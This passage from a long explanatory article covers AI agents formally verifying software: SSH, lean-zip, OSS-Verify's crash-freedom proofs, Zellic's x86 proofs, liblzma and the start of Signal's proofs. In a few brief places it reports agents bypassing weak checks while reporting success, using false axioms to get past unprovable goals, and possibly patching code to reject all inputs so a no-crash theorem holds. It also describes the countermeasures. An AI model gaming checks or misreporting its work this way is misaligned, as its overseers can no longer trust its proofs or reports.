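$$\text{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \text{session\_id}).$$

The symbol ‖ joins strings end to end, and X is a letter that selects which key to derive. The session identifier is the value of H from the connection's first key exchange. The agents' code put these fields in the wrong order. A hash function accepts any bytes in any order, so the mistake causes no run-time error.

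Connecting the program to a different implementation reveals the fault, because the two sides derive different keys and cannot read each other's encrypted messages. A test between two copies of the same program would not reveal it, because both would derive the same wrong keys. The server's signature does not reveal it either, because it covers H and not the derived keys. Philipp's project tested interoperability with OpenSSH, a common SSH program, and strongSwan, which implements IKEv2.

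A short test of this kind could still miss a swap of H and the session identifier, because the two are equal during the first key exchange. The connection would fail only when the two sides renewed their keys, which the SSH standard recommends after every gigabyte of data or every hour, whichever comes first.

The agents' own tests are weaker evidence, because an agent that misreads a standard can make the same mistake in both the code and its test. Philipp did not audit the generated tests separately and relied on the outside implementations as an independent check. Humans also reviewed the specifications. When checks were weak, the agents sometimes tried to bypass them and reported success, so the proofs also need auditing.

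Philipp also suggests having several agents write code and tests independently from the same standard, then comparing the results. This would help most if the agents made different mistakes, but models trained on similar data may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

None of these layers covers the security of the protocol logic, such as whether the TLS code keeps its keys secret and authenticates the other side. For example, a client that does not check the server's signature could connect normally to every honest server and have no run-time errors, but an attacker could impersonate any server to it. Philipp proposes adding Tamarin, a tool that checks protocols for secrecy and authentication. Tamarin analyses a model of a protocol, so someone would still have to show that the code follows the model.

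F*'s *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server* describes how agents connected code to a model in this way for a limited version of TLS 1.3. They wrote a state machine, a formal description of which steps are allowed in which order, and proved that a client and a server follow it. The state machine allows the client to record the server's signature as verified only if it is valid, so the proof would fail for a client that skipped the check. The first verified version took about two weeks and cost around $3,000 in GPT-5.5 tokens. Reviewers need to read a few thousand lines of specification, but not the implementation, which is more than 130,000 lines long.

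The agents also proved that a client and server derive the same keys if they see the same handshake messages. This theorem would not catch a mistake like the one in SSH, because both sides would follow the same faulty specification. The F* team therefore tested its client and server against OpenSSL. The team did not prove that the protocol is cryptographically secure.

### Six hours of supervision

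Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand would. The estimate is based on FrodoKEM alone and compares about six hours of supervision with six weeks of manual work. Six 40-hour weeks are 240 hours, or 40 times the supervision time. A factor of 20 would correspond to either 120 hours of manual work or 12 hours of supervision.

A ratio from one algorithm is weak evidence about the other components. In HACL*, the manual effort alone varied greatly between algorithms. Protocols are difficult in a different way, because their code must handle messages correctly in every state of a connection. The ratio also covers only human supervision, not total cost. Philipp is also cautious about it, and discusses what would follow if the saving "holds even in part".

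The proof results depend less on the author's judgement, because anyone with the source code can rerun GNATprove and check whether it proves the same obligations. The list of defects is less informative because it includes only those that some check caught, so it gives no estimate of how many passed every layer. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the agents' contribution from the supervisor's skill in choosing tasks and checks.

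AdaCore's own trials suggest that preparation matters a great deal. In *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026), an agent translated part of a drone-control system from C++ into about a thousand lines of SPARK. The translation worked in tests, but the agent could prove almost nothing about it. An AdaCore employee then spent a couple of weeks, on and off, helping it prove most of the code free of run-time errors. The agent had made the proof harder by copying general-purpose number types from the C++, which left the provers with no limits on the values. Some proof obligations were also false because the agent had copied bugs, including one that could give a sensor's field of view a negative width. After the employee wrote down the lessons as instructions for the agent, it completed the proof by itself.

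Much of the remaining difficulty in that trial came from floating-point arithmetic and trigonometry. Cryptography mostly uses fixed-size integers, so Philipp's agents had an easier task in this respect.

AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) shows how a proof about one component can leave a harder problem for the code that calls it. In about four hours, an agent proved that the code estimating a simulated rover's position had no run-time errors. The proof assumed that each calculation started from values within certain limits. The calling code must therefore keep the values within those limits through 13 consecutive predictions, because a satellite fix corrects them only after every 13th. The agent and its supervisor tried several ways to prove this, but the bounds they could establish grew too quickly or the statement turned out to be false. They settled for weaker properties, two of which they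 still could not prove. The supervisor had the agent add run-time checks that raise an exception if either of those two fails.

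## lean-zip: a proved decompressor and the bug found in its runtime

For most of Philipp's collection, GNATprove showed only that the code has no run-time errors. The main theorem about lean-zip shows that its output is right, but not that it has no run-time errors. lean-zip implements zlib, a widely used compression format, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A theorem in Lean can refer directly to the program's functions, so lean-zip needs no translation tool like Aeneas.

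Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran the project as an experiment with Claude. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes it in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving, first wrote a readable Lean version of zlib that passed the original library's tests. It then stated and proved theorems about that version with little human guidance. At the end of February, work was still under way on a faster version and a proof that it is equivalent to the first.

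CC's *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) counts about 660 Claude sessions and 653 merged changes between 19 February and 22 April. The number of agents involved is uncertain. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports ten, but de Moura's essay mentions only one. His slides, *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), credit ten agents with a different project, a small verified programming language.

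### The round-trip theorem

Let C(x, ℓ) be the result of compressing the data x at compression level ℓ, and let D be the decompressor. The main theorem is

$$|x| < 2^{30} \;\Longrightarrow\; D(C(x, \ell)) = \text{ok}(x) \quad \text{for all } x,\, \ell.$$

Decompressing a compressed input returns the original data, and "ok" means that D reports no error. The limit of 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte) comes from Claude's proof, not from zlib. The proof used "fuel", a counter that falls with each step so that Lean can verify that a function terminates. The limit ensures that the counter does not run out too early. De Moura expects a human engineer would have removed it. In a later version, which Lean's developers presented in June 2026, the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem holds for all data up to that size. This maximum also protects against zip bombs, small files that expand to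 an enormous size.

The theorem alone does not show that C compresses anything or that D can read a real zlib file, because the equation would also hold if both returned their input unchanged. lean-zip also has proofs about parts of the format, and the tests provide evidence that it works with ordinary zlib data.

For security, the more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only inputs that C produced, while an attacker can send any input. DEFLATE, the compression method zlib uses, shortens data by replacing repeated text with references to earlier output. For example, it can store "banana" as "ban" followed by the instruction "go back 2 bytes and copy 3". This instruction produces "ana", whose last letter is copied from the first byte the instruction wrote.

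Suppose a file begins with this instruction. There is no earlier output to copy, so a careless decompressor written in C would read memory before the start of its buffer. The compressor never produces such a file, so the round-trip theorem does not apply to it. The Lean language protects lean-zip here, because ordinary array accesses in Lean need either a proof that the position is inside the array or a check at runtime. This protection does not depend on the theorem, so an unverified Lean program would have it too.

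### Code without theorems

lean-zip also opens ZIP archives, which contain several compressed files and a directory that lists their names and sizes. The module that reads this directory and extracts the files, `Archive.lean`, had no theorems at all. Nor could Lean prove anything about the original C libraries, which lean-zip offers as an alternative to its own code.

Morrison's README for *lean-zip* lists two known weaknesses in code that handles files and streams. When lean-zip decompresses data piece by piece, it sets no limit on the total output, so the calling program has to watch for zip bombs. Extraction also creates a directory before writing files into it, and between the two steps another user of the same computer could replace the directory with a link to somewhere else. The round-trip theorem could not rule out this attack because it describes neither a file system nor other programs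 changing it.

### Nineteen hours of fuzzing

Kiran Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using a Claude agent to attack lean-zip over a weekend in April 2026. Gopinathan first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the C libraries. An agent that found evidence of the proofs might have stopped early.

Claude ran 16 AFL++ fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, covering six entry points to the library: ZIP extraction, gzip, raw DEFLATE, two kinds of tar archive, and compression. AddressSanitizer, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer and Valgrind checked for memory errors and other undefined behaviour. Claude also ran two static analysis tools and wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib.

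The fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs, about 1,500 per second, and found four inputs that crashed the program. Gopinathan traced two faults, neither of them in code that a theorem covered:

- The archive reader trusted a size in the ZIP directory without checking it, so a tiny file could exhaust the computer's memory.
- Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses, could write past the end of a buffer.

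The tools found no memory errors or undefined behaviour in the C code that Lean had generated from lean-zip.

### From a size field to a buffer overflow

Both faults came from the same missing check in the archive reader. A ZIP directory records the compressed size of each file in bytes, and in large archives this number has 64 bits. lean-zip passed this number to the runtime as the number of bytes to read, without first checking that the archive was large enough to contain them. The ordinary `unzip` program makes this check.

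To read n bytes, the runtime allocated one block of memory for a 24-byte header and the data. Simplified, its C code did this:

```c
block = allocate(24 + n);
fread(block + 24, 1, n, file);
```

The machine computes 24 + n in 64-bit arithmetic, so the sum wraps around at 2⁶⁴, just as the sum in the 16-byte copying routine wrapped at 256. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the true sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, but the machine computes 23.

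| Size in the directory | Bytes the runtime requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 124 | The read works normally |
| 2⁶², about 4.6 exabytes | 2⁶² + 24 | The allocation fails and the program stops |
| 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 23 | The program writes outside the block |

In the last case, the block is too small for the header. The second line starts writing at position 24, outside the block, and `fread` may continue for up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. In practice it stops at the end of the file, so the attacker decides how many bytes overwrite the neighbouring memory and what they contain. A 156-byte archive is enough to trigger the overflow. Gopinathan demonstrated the memory error but not an attack that takes control of the program.

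Only the 24 largest values of n make the sum wrap, but fuzzers and attackers try extreme values such as 2⁶⁴ − 1 early.

Gopinathan reproduced the overflow without lean-zip, using a five-line Lean program that writes "hello" to a file and then requests a read of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to the development build of 11 April, and the function that supplies random bytes had the same flaw.

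Lean's developers fixed the bug quickly. The release notes for Lean 4.29.1 (2026), dated 14 April, list the fix as the release's only change. The runtime now reports an out-of-memory error when the sum would overflow. The developers also added overflow checks to the other relevant allocation code, so that similar mistakes would cause a crash instead of memory corruption. They released the same fix for the previous version of Lean that day, as version 4.28.1.

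The repair does not prevent the crash caused by a directory entry that gives a size of 2⁶², because 2⁶² + 24 doesn't wrap. To prevent that crash, lean-zip itself has to compare the size with the length of the archive.

### Why the theorem is still true

In Lean's logic, a byte array is a finite sequence of bytes, with no address, header or memory limit. C and D are mathematical functions on such sequences. Lean's proof kernel checked that the round-trip equation follows from their definitions, and a fault in the runtime cannot change that.

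The executable differs from the Lean definitions that the theorem describes. Lean's compiler translates the definitions into C, a C compiler turns that into machine code, and the result calls a runtime written in C and C++. For many basic operations, Lean's developers have replaced the logical definition with handwritten C code because the definition would run far too slowly. The operation that reads a file has no logical definition, only a declared result type, and C code determines what it does. The theorem applies to the executable only if all of these parts behave as assumed in the logic, which lean-zip's proofs do not establish.

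*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes another bug, in which a function's compiled code contradicted its logical definition. The function extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an enormously high position, it returns an empty string according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. A correct proof that a program outputs nothing in this case would therefore not have held for the compiled program.

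The fault could also produce false theorems. Lean has a command, `native_decide`, that proves a statement by compiling it, running it and accepting the result. Trail of Bits used ordinary evaluation to prove that the piece was empty and `native_decide` to prove that it was not. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's proof kernel was not at fault, because it had accepted the compiled result as an axiom, which Lean lists when a user asks what the theorem depends on. SymCrypt's proofs also rely on two compiled decision procedures, so both the proofs and the program depend on the compiler.

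Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of this bug about three hours after the report, and corrected the disagreement itself five days after the report. Bugs in the proof kernel are a separate and more serious problem. Lean had one in July 2026, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

### Did verification work?

An agent attacked the library with standard tools for 19 hours and the proved code did not fail, which supports the case for verification. The faults were in code the proofs did not cover. Claude, unaware of the proofs, called lean-zip "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". Gopinathan compares the result with a 2011 study of C compilers, which found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

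The fuzzing is weaker evidence for the theorem than this suggests. The memory-error detectors would not have caught a decompressed file that differed from the original, which is the error the theorem rules out. The clean result is mostly evidence for Lean's memory-safe design and the compiler's translation into C. A weekend is also a short time to fuzz, since FFmpeg's slice-counter bug went undetected through years of fuzzing.

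A 156-byte file could still crash the program or corrupt its memory. Someone who opens an untrusted archive runs the directory reader, the runtime and the proved decompressor together, and a crash does the same damage whichever part causes it. A security engineer would look first at the archive reader, because an attacker completely controls the data it handles. Yet in their June talk, Lean's developers summarised the project by saying that an AI had "proved the code correct".

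That summary is accurate for compression followed by decompression but misleading for the library as a whole. The title of Gopinathan's article has the opposite problem, because the proofs did not cover the archive reader and the article reports no bug in the code they did cover. A certificate listing the functions it covers would have prevented both misunderstandings.

The two faults need different remedies. For the archive reader, someone could try to prove that it never requests more bytes than the archive contains. That proof would have failed on the original code and exposed the missing check. Adding the check would also have prevented a ZIP file from triggering the runtime's overflow, though other Lean programs would have remained vulnerable.

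No theorem about lean-zip's source code could have revealed the mistake in the runtime. A project can avoid relying on Lean's compiler by using a purpose-built tool to translate its code for deployment, as SampCert does. SampCert is a verified Lean library that generates the random noise Amazon's cloud service AWS adds to statistics to protect individuals' privacy. Its users have to trust the translation tool instead of the compiler. Proofs about the compiled machine code go further because they can cover the runtime's instructions as well as the program's.

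## Crash-freedom proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Claude wrote the proofs, which cover 239 small test programs that call these libraries. The proofs show that no input under 64 MB makes any of these programs crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

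### From a harness to a theorem

A fuzzer produces strings of bytes, but a library is a set of functions with their own arguments. Developers therefore write a harness, a small program that turns the bytes into function calls. Here is a harness for a C version of the 16-byte copying routine:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  uint8_t buf[16];
  if (size < 2) return 0;
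  uint8_t offset = data[0], n = data[1];
  if (size - 2 < n) return 0;
  if (copy_into(buf, data + 2, offset, n))
    assert(memcmp(buf + offset, data + 2, n) == 0);
  return 0;
}
```

The first two bytes of the input supply the offset and n, and the rest is the data to copy. If fewer than n bytes remain, the harness stops, because the routine's precondition requires a source of at least n bytes. Without that line, the harness could cause a memory error that isn't a bug in the library. The assertion checks that the copied bytes arrived in the right place.

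OSS-Fuzz runs harnesses like this one on millions of inputs. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how Anthropic and Theorem's system, which they call OSS-Verify, turns a harness into a theorem about all inputs:

- A compiler builds the library, the harness and all supporting code into one executable for RISC-V, a type of processor with a simple, openly published instruction set. For C and C++ code it adds the checks of AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, so that memory errors and operations with no defined meaning in C stop the program.
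- A tool combines the executable with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates a statement in Rocq that the program never crashes.
- Claude writes a proof of the statement, and Rocq's proof kernel checks it.

If B is the executable, the statement is roughly

$$|x| < 64\text{ MB} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{run}(B, x, e) \text{ ends in a normal exit} \quad \text{for all } x,\, e.$$

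Here x is the input, and e is everything the program doesn't control, such as how Linux responds to its requests and where its data is in memory. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. The theorem also says that the program must end, so it rules out infinite loops, which Necula's system did not.

Every assertion in the harness becomes part of the theorem. Some harnesses compress their input, decompress the result and check that it matches the original. Proving that such a harness never fails establishes the same round-trip property Claude proved for lean-zip, but for existing compiled code and only for inputs under the limit.

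The limit on input size is a setting, but raising it requires generating and proving a new statement. At 64 MB, the theorem covers many of the faults that need unusually large inputs. For example, FFmpeg's slice-counter bug needed 65,536 slices in a frame, which would fit if each slice took up less than about 1,000 bytes. But a 32-bit counter that goes up by one per input byte wraps only after 4 GB, so the theorem can be true of a program with this overflow.

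Neither people nor agents write specifications for OSS-Verify. This avoids mistakes like those agents made when they wrote specifications in *SWE-Proof*, and it prevents Claude from weakening the theorem to make it easier to prove. However, the theorem covers only what the harness does.

### A model of RISC-V and Linux

The theorem refers to "running" an executable, so Rocq needs a definition of what that means. The processor model describes the machine's state, which consists of the registers, the memory and the address of the next instruction, and defines how each instruction changes it. The loop of the copying routine might compile to these seven instructions:

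```asm
loop:
  beq  t0, a3, done    # stop if i = n
  add  t1, a1, t0      # address of src[i]
  lbu  t2, 0(t1)       # load that byte
  add  t3, a0, t0      # address of buf[offset + i]
  sb   t2, 0(t3)       # store the byte there
  addi t0, t0, 1       # i = i + 1
  j    loop
```

The names `buf`, `i` and `n` now appear only in the comments. `i` is now in register `t0`, and `n` is in `a3`. Memory is one long row of bytes, and nothing in it marks where the buffer ends and other data begins.

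In Dafny, the invariant i ≤ n was enough to show that each write stays inside the array. Here a proof needs the same fact about `t0` and `a3`, and several others that Dafny supplied automatically. The n addresses starting at `a0` must belong to the buffer, and the source bytes must be readable. The loop must also leave everything else in memory unchanged, including the saved return address. If a stray write changed that address, the processor would jump to the wrong place when the function returned, and no later step of the proof would hold.

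This bookkeeping probably explains much of the proofs' length. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines of Rocq for an executable of 18,000 instructions, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). The total is about 180 million lines. Keles (2026) says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines for the project. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes drafts and failed attempts.

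The proof needs a model of Linux as well as the processor, because a program relies on the operating system to read files and obtain more memory. The Linux model defines the possible results of each request, and the proof has to cover all of them. If the model allows a read to return fewer bytes than requested, as real Linux does, then the crash-freedom theorem may be false for a program that assumes a full buffer. The model also limits the program to a fixed amount of memory.

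The theorem does not cover Linux itself. The model describes what the kernel should do for a process, but no proof shows that the kernel's millions of lines of code do it.

### Removing the compiler from the trusted base

OSS-Verify's theorems are about the bytes that the compiler produced, so unlike seL4's original proof and the SymCrypt proofs, they do not depend on a correct compiler. If the compiler mistakenly dropped a necessary bounds check, Claude would be unable to prove that the program never crashes.

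Because the proofs are about the executable, the source language also does not matter. Nobody has to define C or C++ formally in Rocq or rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification.

Lim and colleagues list what people still have to trust:

- the harness and the exact statement of the theorem;
- the models of RISC-V and Linux;
- the Rocq checker and the platform it runs on, including the OCaml compiler that builds it.

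All 239 proofs use the same models and checker, so a thorough review of these applies to all of them. Only the harness differs between targets, and it is usually short.

However, the theorem removes the compiler from the trusted base only for the one compiled file it covers. A Linux distribution that compiles the same library with other settings, or for another processor, gets a different file, to which the theorem does not apply. Anyone who treats the theorem as evidence about the new build is relying on the compiler again.

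### How a stuck proof exposes a bug

If the copying routine contains the naive check, whose 8-bit sum can wrap around, Claude can't prove that every write stays inside the buffer. For instance, with offset = 17 and n = 239, the sum wraps to 0, so the check passes and the first write goes to index 17.

A prover that can't finish a step may have chosen a bad approach, or the step may be impossible because the program is wrong. In this case, a counterexample shows that the program is wrong and gives the agent an input to run. The input is the bytes 17 and 239 followed by 239 bytes of data, and AddressSanitizer stops the program when it runs on this input.

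AddressSanitizer surrounds each buffer with a forbidden zone. A write far beyond the end of the buffer, such as one to index 250, can jump over that zone and land in other memory in use, where the tool may not detect it. A theorem that no check ever fails therefore covers only the memory errors that AddressSanitizer detects. In this example the limitation doesn't matter, because the theorem covers every input and the input with offset 17 makes it false. But the theorem could still be true of code with a bug whose writes always jumped over the forbidden zone and never made the program crash later.

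OSS-Verify found hundreds of bugs in libraries that OSS-Fuzz had already tested, and Anthropic notes that some had gone undetected for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser (CVE-2026-56132). Others were logic errors. According to Lim and colleagues, some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach.

Fuzzers work best on small inputs because they depend on speed. To match the rate of the lean-zip fuzzing with 20 MB files, the fuzzers would have had to process 30 GB of data every second. Changing a few bytes at random is also unlikely to produce a large file with the right structure. A proof by induction can cover inputs of any length.

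### Patched libraries

When Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library. The system then compiles the new version and generates a new theorem, which Claude tries to prove.

The agent could cheat by editing the program, although it can't alter the theorem directly and Rocq rejects invalid proofs. For example, a parser changed to reject every document would never crash. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches in the agent's score and gave it extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. They also logged and audited every patch.

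The copying routine shows why such a proof is useful. Replacing the naive check with the correct one changes the routine's behaviour for 4,199 pairs of offset and n, all of which would have caused an overflow. A patch that made the routine refuse all requests would also satisfy the no-crash theorem, but it would affect the 153 safe pairs too. A reviewer who sees the exact set of affected inputs can tell the two patches apart without studying the code.

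A proof about a patched library doesn't apply to the version people have installed, which still has the bug until the library's developers adopt the patch and users update.

Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with previously unreleased parts of the trusted base, and has invited others to check them. It is also publishing the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove. The 239 proofs are therefore only the successful attempts, and their number doesn't measure how often Claude fails. Outsiders cannot verify that the proofs for the patched targets exist. Anthropic may have a good reason to withhold them, since a proof about a patched library could lead attackers to a bug that users have not yet fixed.

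### From the test programs to ordinary use

A harness makes only the calls its author chose. For example, Lim and colleagues construct a library that passes even though reading from it twice causes an out-of-bounds read. Other differences between the theorem and ordinary use come from the models.

The models cover only single-threaded programs. In a program with several threads, one may free memory while another is still using it, and a single-threaded harness can't produce that fault. The models also require static linking, which copies all supporting code into the executable. Most programs link dynamically, loading this code at startup from separate files that may differ between computers.

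The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V and linked with musl, a simpler alternative to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that Anthropic acknowledges most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors. Most people also use glibc rather than musl.

Most source-level bugs would affect every processor, so a proof for RISC-V is still good evidence about the same code on x86. But there are exceptions. The C standard lets each platform decide whether a plain `char` can be negative. Consider a lookup in a table of 256 entries:

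```c
char c = data[0];
return table[c];
```

By default, a `char` on RISC-V Linux ranges from 0 to 255, so the lookup is always inside the table. On x86 it ranges from −128 to 127, so an input byte of 200 becomes −56 and the program reads memory before the start of the table. A no-crash theorem for the RISC-V executable could be true while the x86 executable has a memory error.

The theorem also sets no limit on how long a program may run, as long as it eventually stops. *libexpat fixes 5 vulnerabilities*, an advisory from the Czech research network CESNET, lists a flaw disclosed on 27 November 2026 in which an inefficient algorithm lets an attacker stall the parser with a document that repeatedly declares the same attributes. If a program's work grows with the square of the input's length, 64 MB of input could require about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps. At a billion steps per second, that takes about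 seven weeks, and the program would still exit normally. Proofs of crash freedom therefore don't cover this class of vulnerability, which matters a great deal for servers.

### Specifications that do not come from a harness

Two smaller experiments from the same project used more demanding specifications. In one, OpenNET reports, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. The kernel implementation was existing C code, unlike lean-zip, which was new code in a language designed for proofs. The specification came from a published standard, as it did for HACL* and SymCrypt.

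In the other experiment, Claude generated a Rust interpreter for part of Python. A proof in Verus shows that the interpreter follows a formal definition of how Python programs behave. That definition also needs checking, because Python's reference manual is written in prose and the behavior of the standard interpreter, CPython, determines many details in practice. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 programs where they differed were all known edge cases.

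### x86 and glibc

On 30 October 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about an x86 executable. Leip believes it is the first published machine-checked proof that follows a 64-bit x86 program with glibc from start to finish. The work began in mid-September and used AI models guided by human experts. The processor model and proofs are written in Lean.

Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, which runs a lot of code before it calls `main`, the function where a C programmer's own code begins. The proof has to cover all of that code, and a plain C program built with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before `main` as one built with musl on RISC-V.

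During this startup, glibc examines the processor and picks the fastest version of several basic functions. One of them is `strcmp`, which compares two strings, and startup code also calls it. The difference from musl is large:

| `strcmp` | musl on RISC-V | glibc on the x86 processor Zellic used |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 14 | 316 |
| Jumps or branches | 4 | 45 |
| Return instructions | 1 | 12 |

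The musl version compares one byte at a time. The glibc version is hand-optimised assembly that uses AVX-512 instructions, which handle many bytes at once. Such fast string functions may read past the end of a string on purpose and ignore the extra bytes. The processor manages memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, and it allows such a read only if the program has access to every page being read. A 32-byte read that starts at position 4,080 of a page extends 16 bytes into the next page, and the program crashes if it can't access that page. The function has to test for this case, and a proof has to show that the test always works.

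The theorem covers the program from when Linux loads it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. It states that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may still get stuck or crash in glibc's startup code, though the theorem limits what the program can do in that case, such as what it may print. If no run ever reached `main`, the main part of the theorem would be true but useless, but a single ordinary run is enough to rule that out.

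The theorem holds only under narrow assumptions. The processor must match the one in Zellic's test machine, because glibc might use another version of `strcmp` on a different processor, and the theorem would not apply to it. A small piece of code that Linux places in every process must be absent or identical to the one on the test machine. Linux must grant all requests for memory, nothing outside the process may interfere with it, and the user must not have changed glibc's settings.

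Zellic replaced RISC-V and musl with the architecture and C library that most servers use, but kept the restriction to one thread and static linking. It has published proofs about only a few programs, compared with OSS-Verify's 239 harnesses. The result shows that proofs about x86 executables are possible, but it is still unclear whether they can be produced for a hundred libraries at acceptable cost. Zellic describes its release as a research preview.

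### Source-level proofs for liblzma

*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, August 2026) reports proofs about decoding functions in liblzma, the compression library in the xz tools. The proofs address memory errors, which the paper calls the largest class of exploited flaws in C and C++. They would not have stopped the backdoor that made liblzma famous in 2024, because the attacker's backdoor worked through the release and build process.

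Agents wrote these proofs about C source code, one function at a time. A tool from the verified compiler CompCert translates each function into Clight, a simplified form of C with a formal definition in Rocq. People then approve a contract for the function, which includes a precondition and states what memory the function may use. The proof shows that if the precondition holds, the function never performs an operation that Clight leaves undefined, such as an invalid memory access. It also shows that if the function then returns, its result matches a mathematical model of the decoder.

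A contract covers more situations than a harness. For example, liblzma may run out of input in the middle of a header, return to its caller and continue when more data arrives. A harness that supplies all the data at once would never exercise this behavior. The contract has to describe every state the decoder may have stopped in, and the proof then covers any caller that satisfies the contract.

For example, the functions must handle the decoder's dictionary correctly. It holds recent output in a circular buffer, where the first position follows the last. If the buffer has 8 bytes and the decoder is at position 1, an instruction to go back 3 bytes refers to position 6, but simple subtraction gives −2, which is outside the buffer. The source and destination of a copy may also overlap, as in the "banana" example. An attacker can choose how far back to go because the distance comes from the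 compressed file.

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic | liblzma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the proof | Whole RISC-V executable | Whole x86 executable | Single C functions |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean | Rocq |
| Source of the specification | Existing fuzzing harness | Statement about a particular program | Contracts approved by people |
| Callers covered | The harness | The program itself | Any that meet the contract |
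| Compiler trusted | No | No | Yes, unless it is CompCert |

The function-level proofs also do not show that a function terminates. They assume that every called function meets its contract, and do not by themselves show that separately maintained contracts for a caller and the function it calls agree. They leave out the code that parses `.xz` files and checks their integrity, as well as all compression code. The paper reports 22 finished function proofs in its introduction but 27 in its abstract.

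The largest proof is for `lzma_decode`, the core of the decoder. In the original function, a `switch` statement jumps into the middle of a loop, which the verification tool does not support, so the team rewrote the function as an explicit state machine. The theorem is therefore about a modified version, much as some of Claude's proofs are about patched libraries. The rewritten function has 338 lines, or 1,934 after macro expansion, and the proof has 183,268 lines.

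Agents needed 1,595 sessions over 70 days to construct the proofs. They were not allowed to change a contract or a theorem. If an agent concluded that a goal was unprovable, it had to explain why, propose one exact correction and show that the correction was true of the C code. A person decided whether to accept the correction. In CryptoProver's early runs, agents had used false axioms to get past goals they couldn't prove. In this project, programs blocked the most common violations, and the team listed the axioms each finished proof relied on.

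The work uncovered a small flaw that a proof about an executable could easily miss. When the decoder receives no input in a certain mode, it adds zero to a null pointer and subtracts one null pointer from another. The C standard defines neither operation, so a compiler may optimise the code as if they never happen. On an ordinary processor, both operations just add or subtract zeros. A theorem about machine code would be false only if a sanitizer had inserted a check for them or the compiler had optimised the code in a harmful way.

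Checking a single file could take hours and up to 20 GB of memory, and the team worked on a machine with 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. After the proofs were finished, agents revised them to make them faster to check, and cut the time by at least 30% for most of the files they worked on. Re-running the largest proofs still takes time and a powerful computer.

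## Signal: proofs about compiled messaging code

A messaging program could be proved free of crashes and memory errors and still send every message unencrypted. The F* team's verified TLS client and server follow a formal state machine, which is closer to what users want, but the team did not prove that the protocol keeps anything secret. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs that cover both a protocol's security and its code. The researchers, at Google DeepMind and Google, had AI agents verify parts of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. The proofs are about the compiled machine code.

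### What the theorems promise Alice and Bob

The theorems concern a conversation between two people, here called Alice and Bob, and cover four properties:

- Confidentiality: an attacker cannot learn what a message contains.
- Authenticity: if Bob's program accepts a message as Alice's, then Alice's program sent it.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals keys today cannot read earlier messages.
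- Post-compromise security: after a theft, later messages become secret again once the two programs have updated their keys without interference.

According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026), the attacker in these theorems controls both the network and Signal's servers, and may also have stolen either long-term keys or everything that one party's program has stored. A crash-freedom theorem covers every input, but these theorems must also cover every strategy of an attacker who picks each input after seeing the program's earlier output.

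Signal's method for agreeing on keys has two parts. The first, a handshake called PQXDH, gives Alice and Bob an initial shared key. It builds on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method from the 1970s in which Alice picks a secret number a and sends $g^a$, and Bob picks a secret number b and sends $g^b$. Both can compute $g^{ab}$, but an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer cannot feasibly do so. PQXDH hashes several such values together with another secret, s, which Alice sends using a method designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker needs all of these values to compute the key.

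The second part, the Triple Ratchet, changes the key for every message. In simplified form, each program keeps a chain key c and computes

$$m_i = H(c_i, \text{“message”}), \qquad c_{i+1} = H(c_i, \text{“next”}),$$

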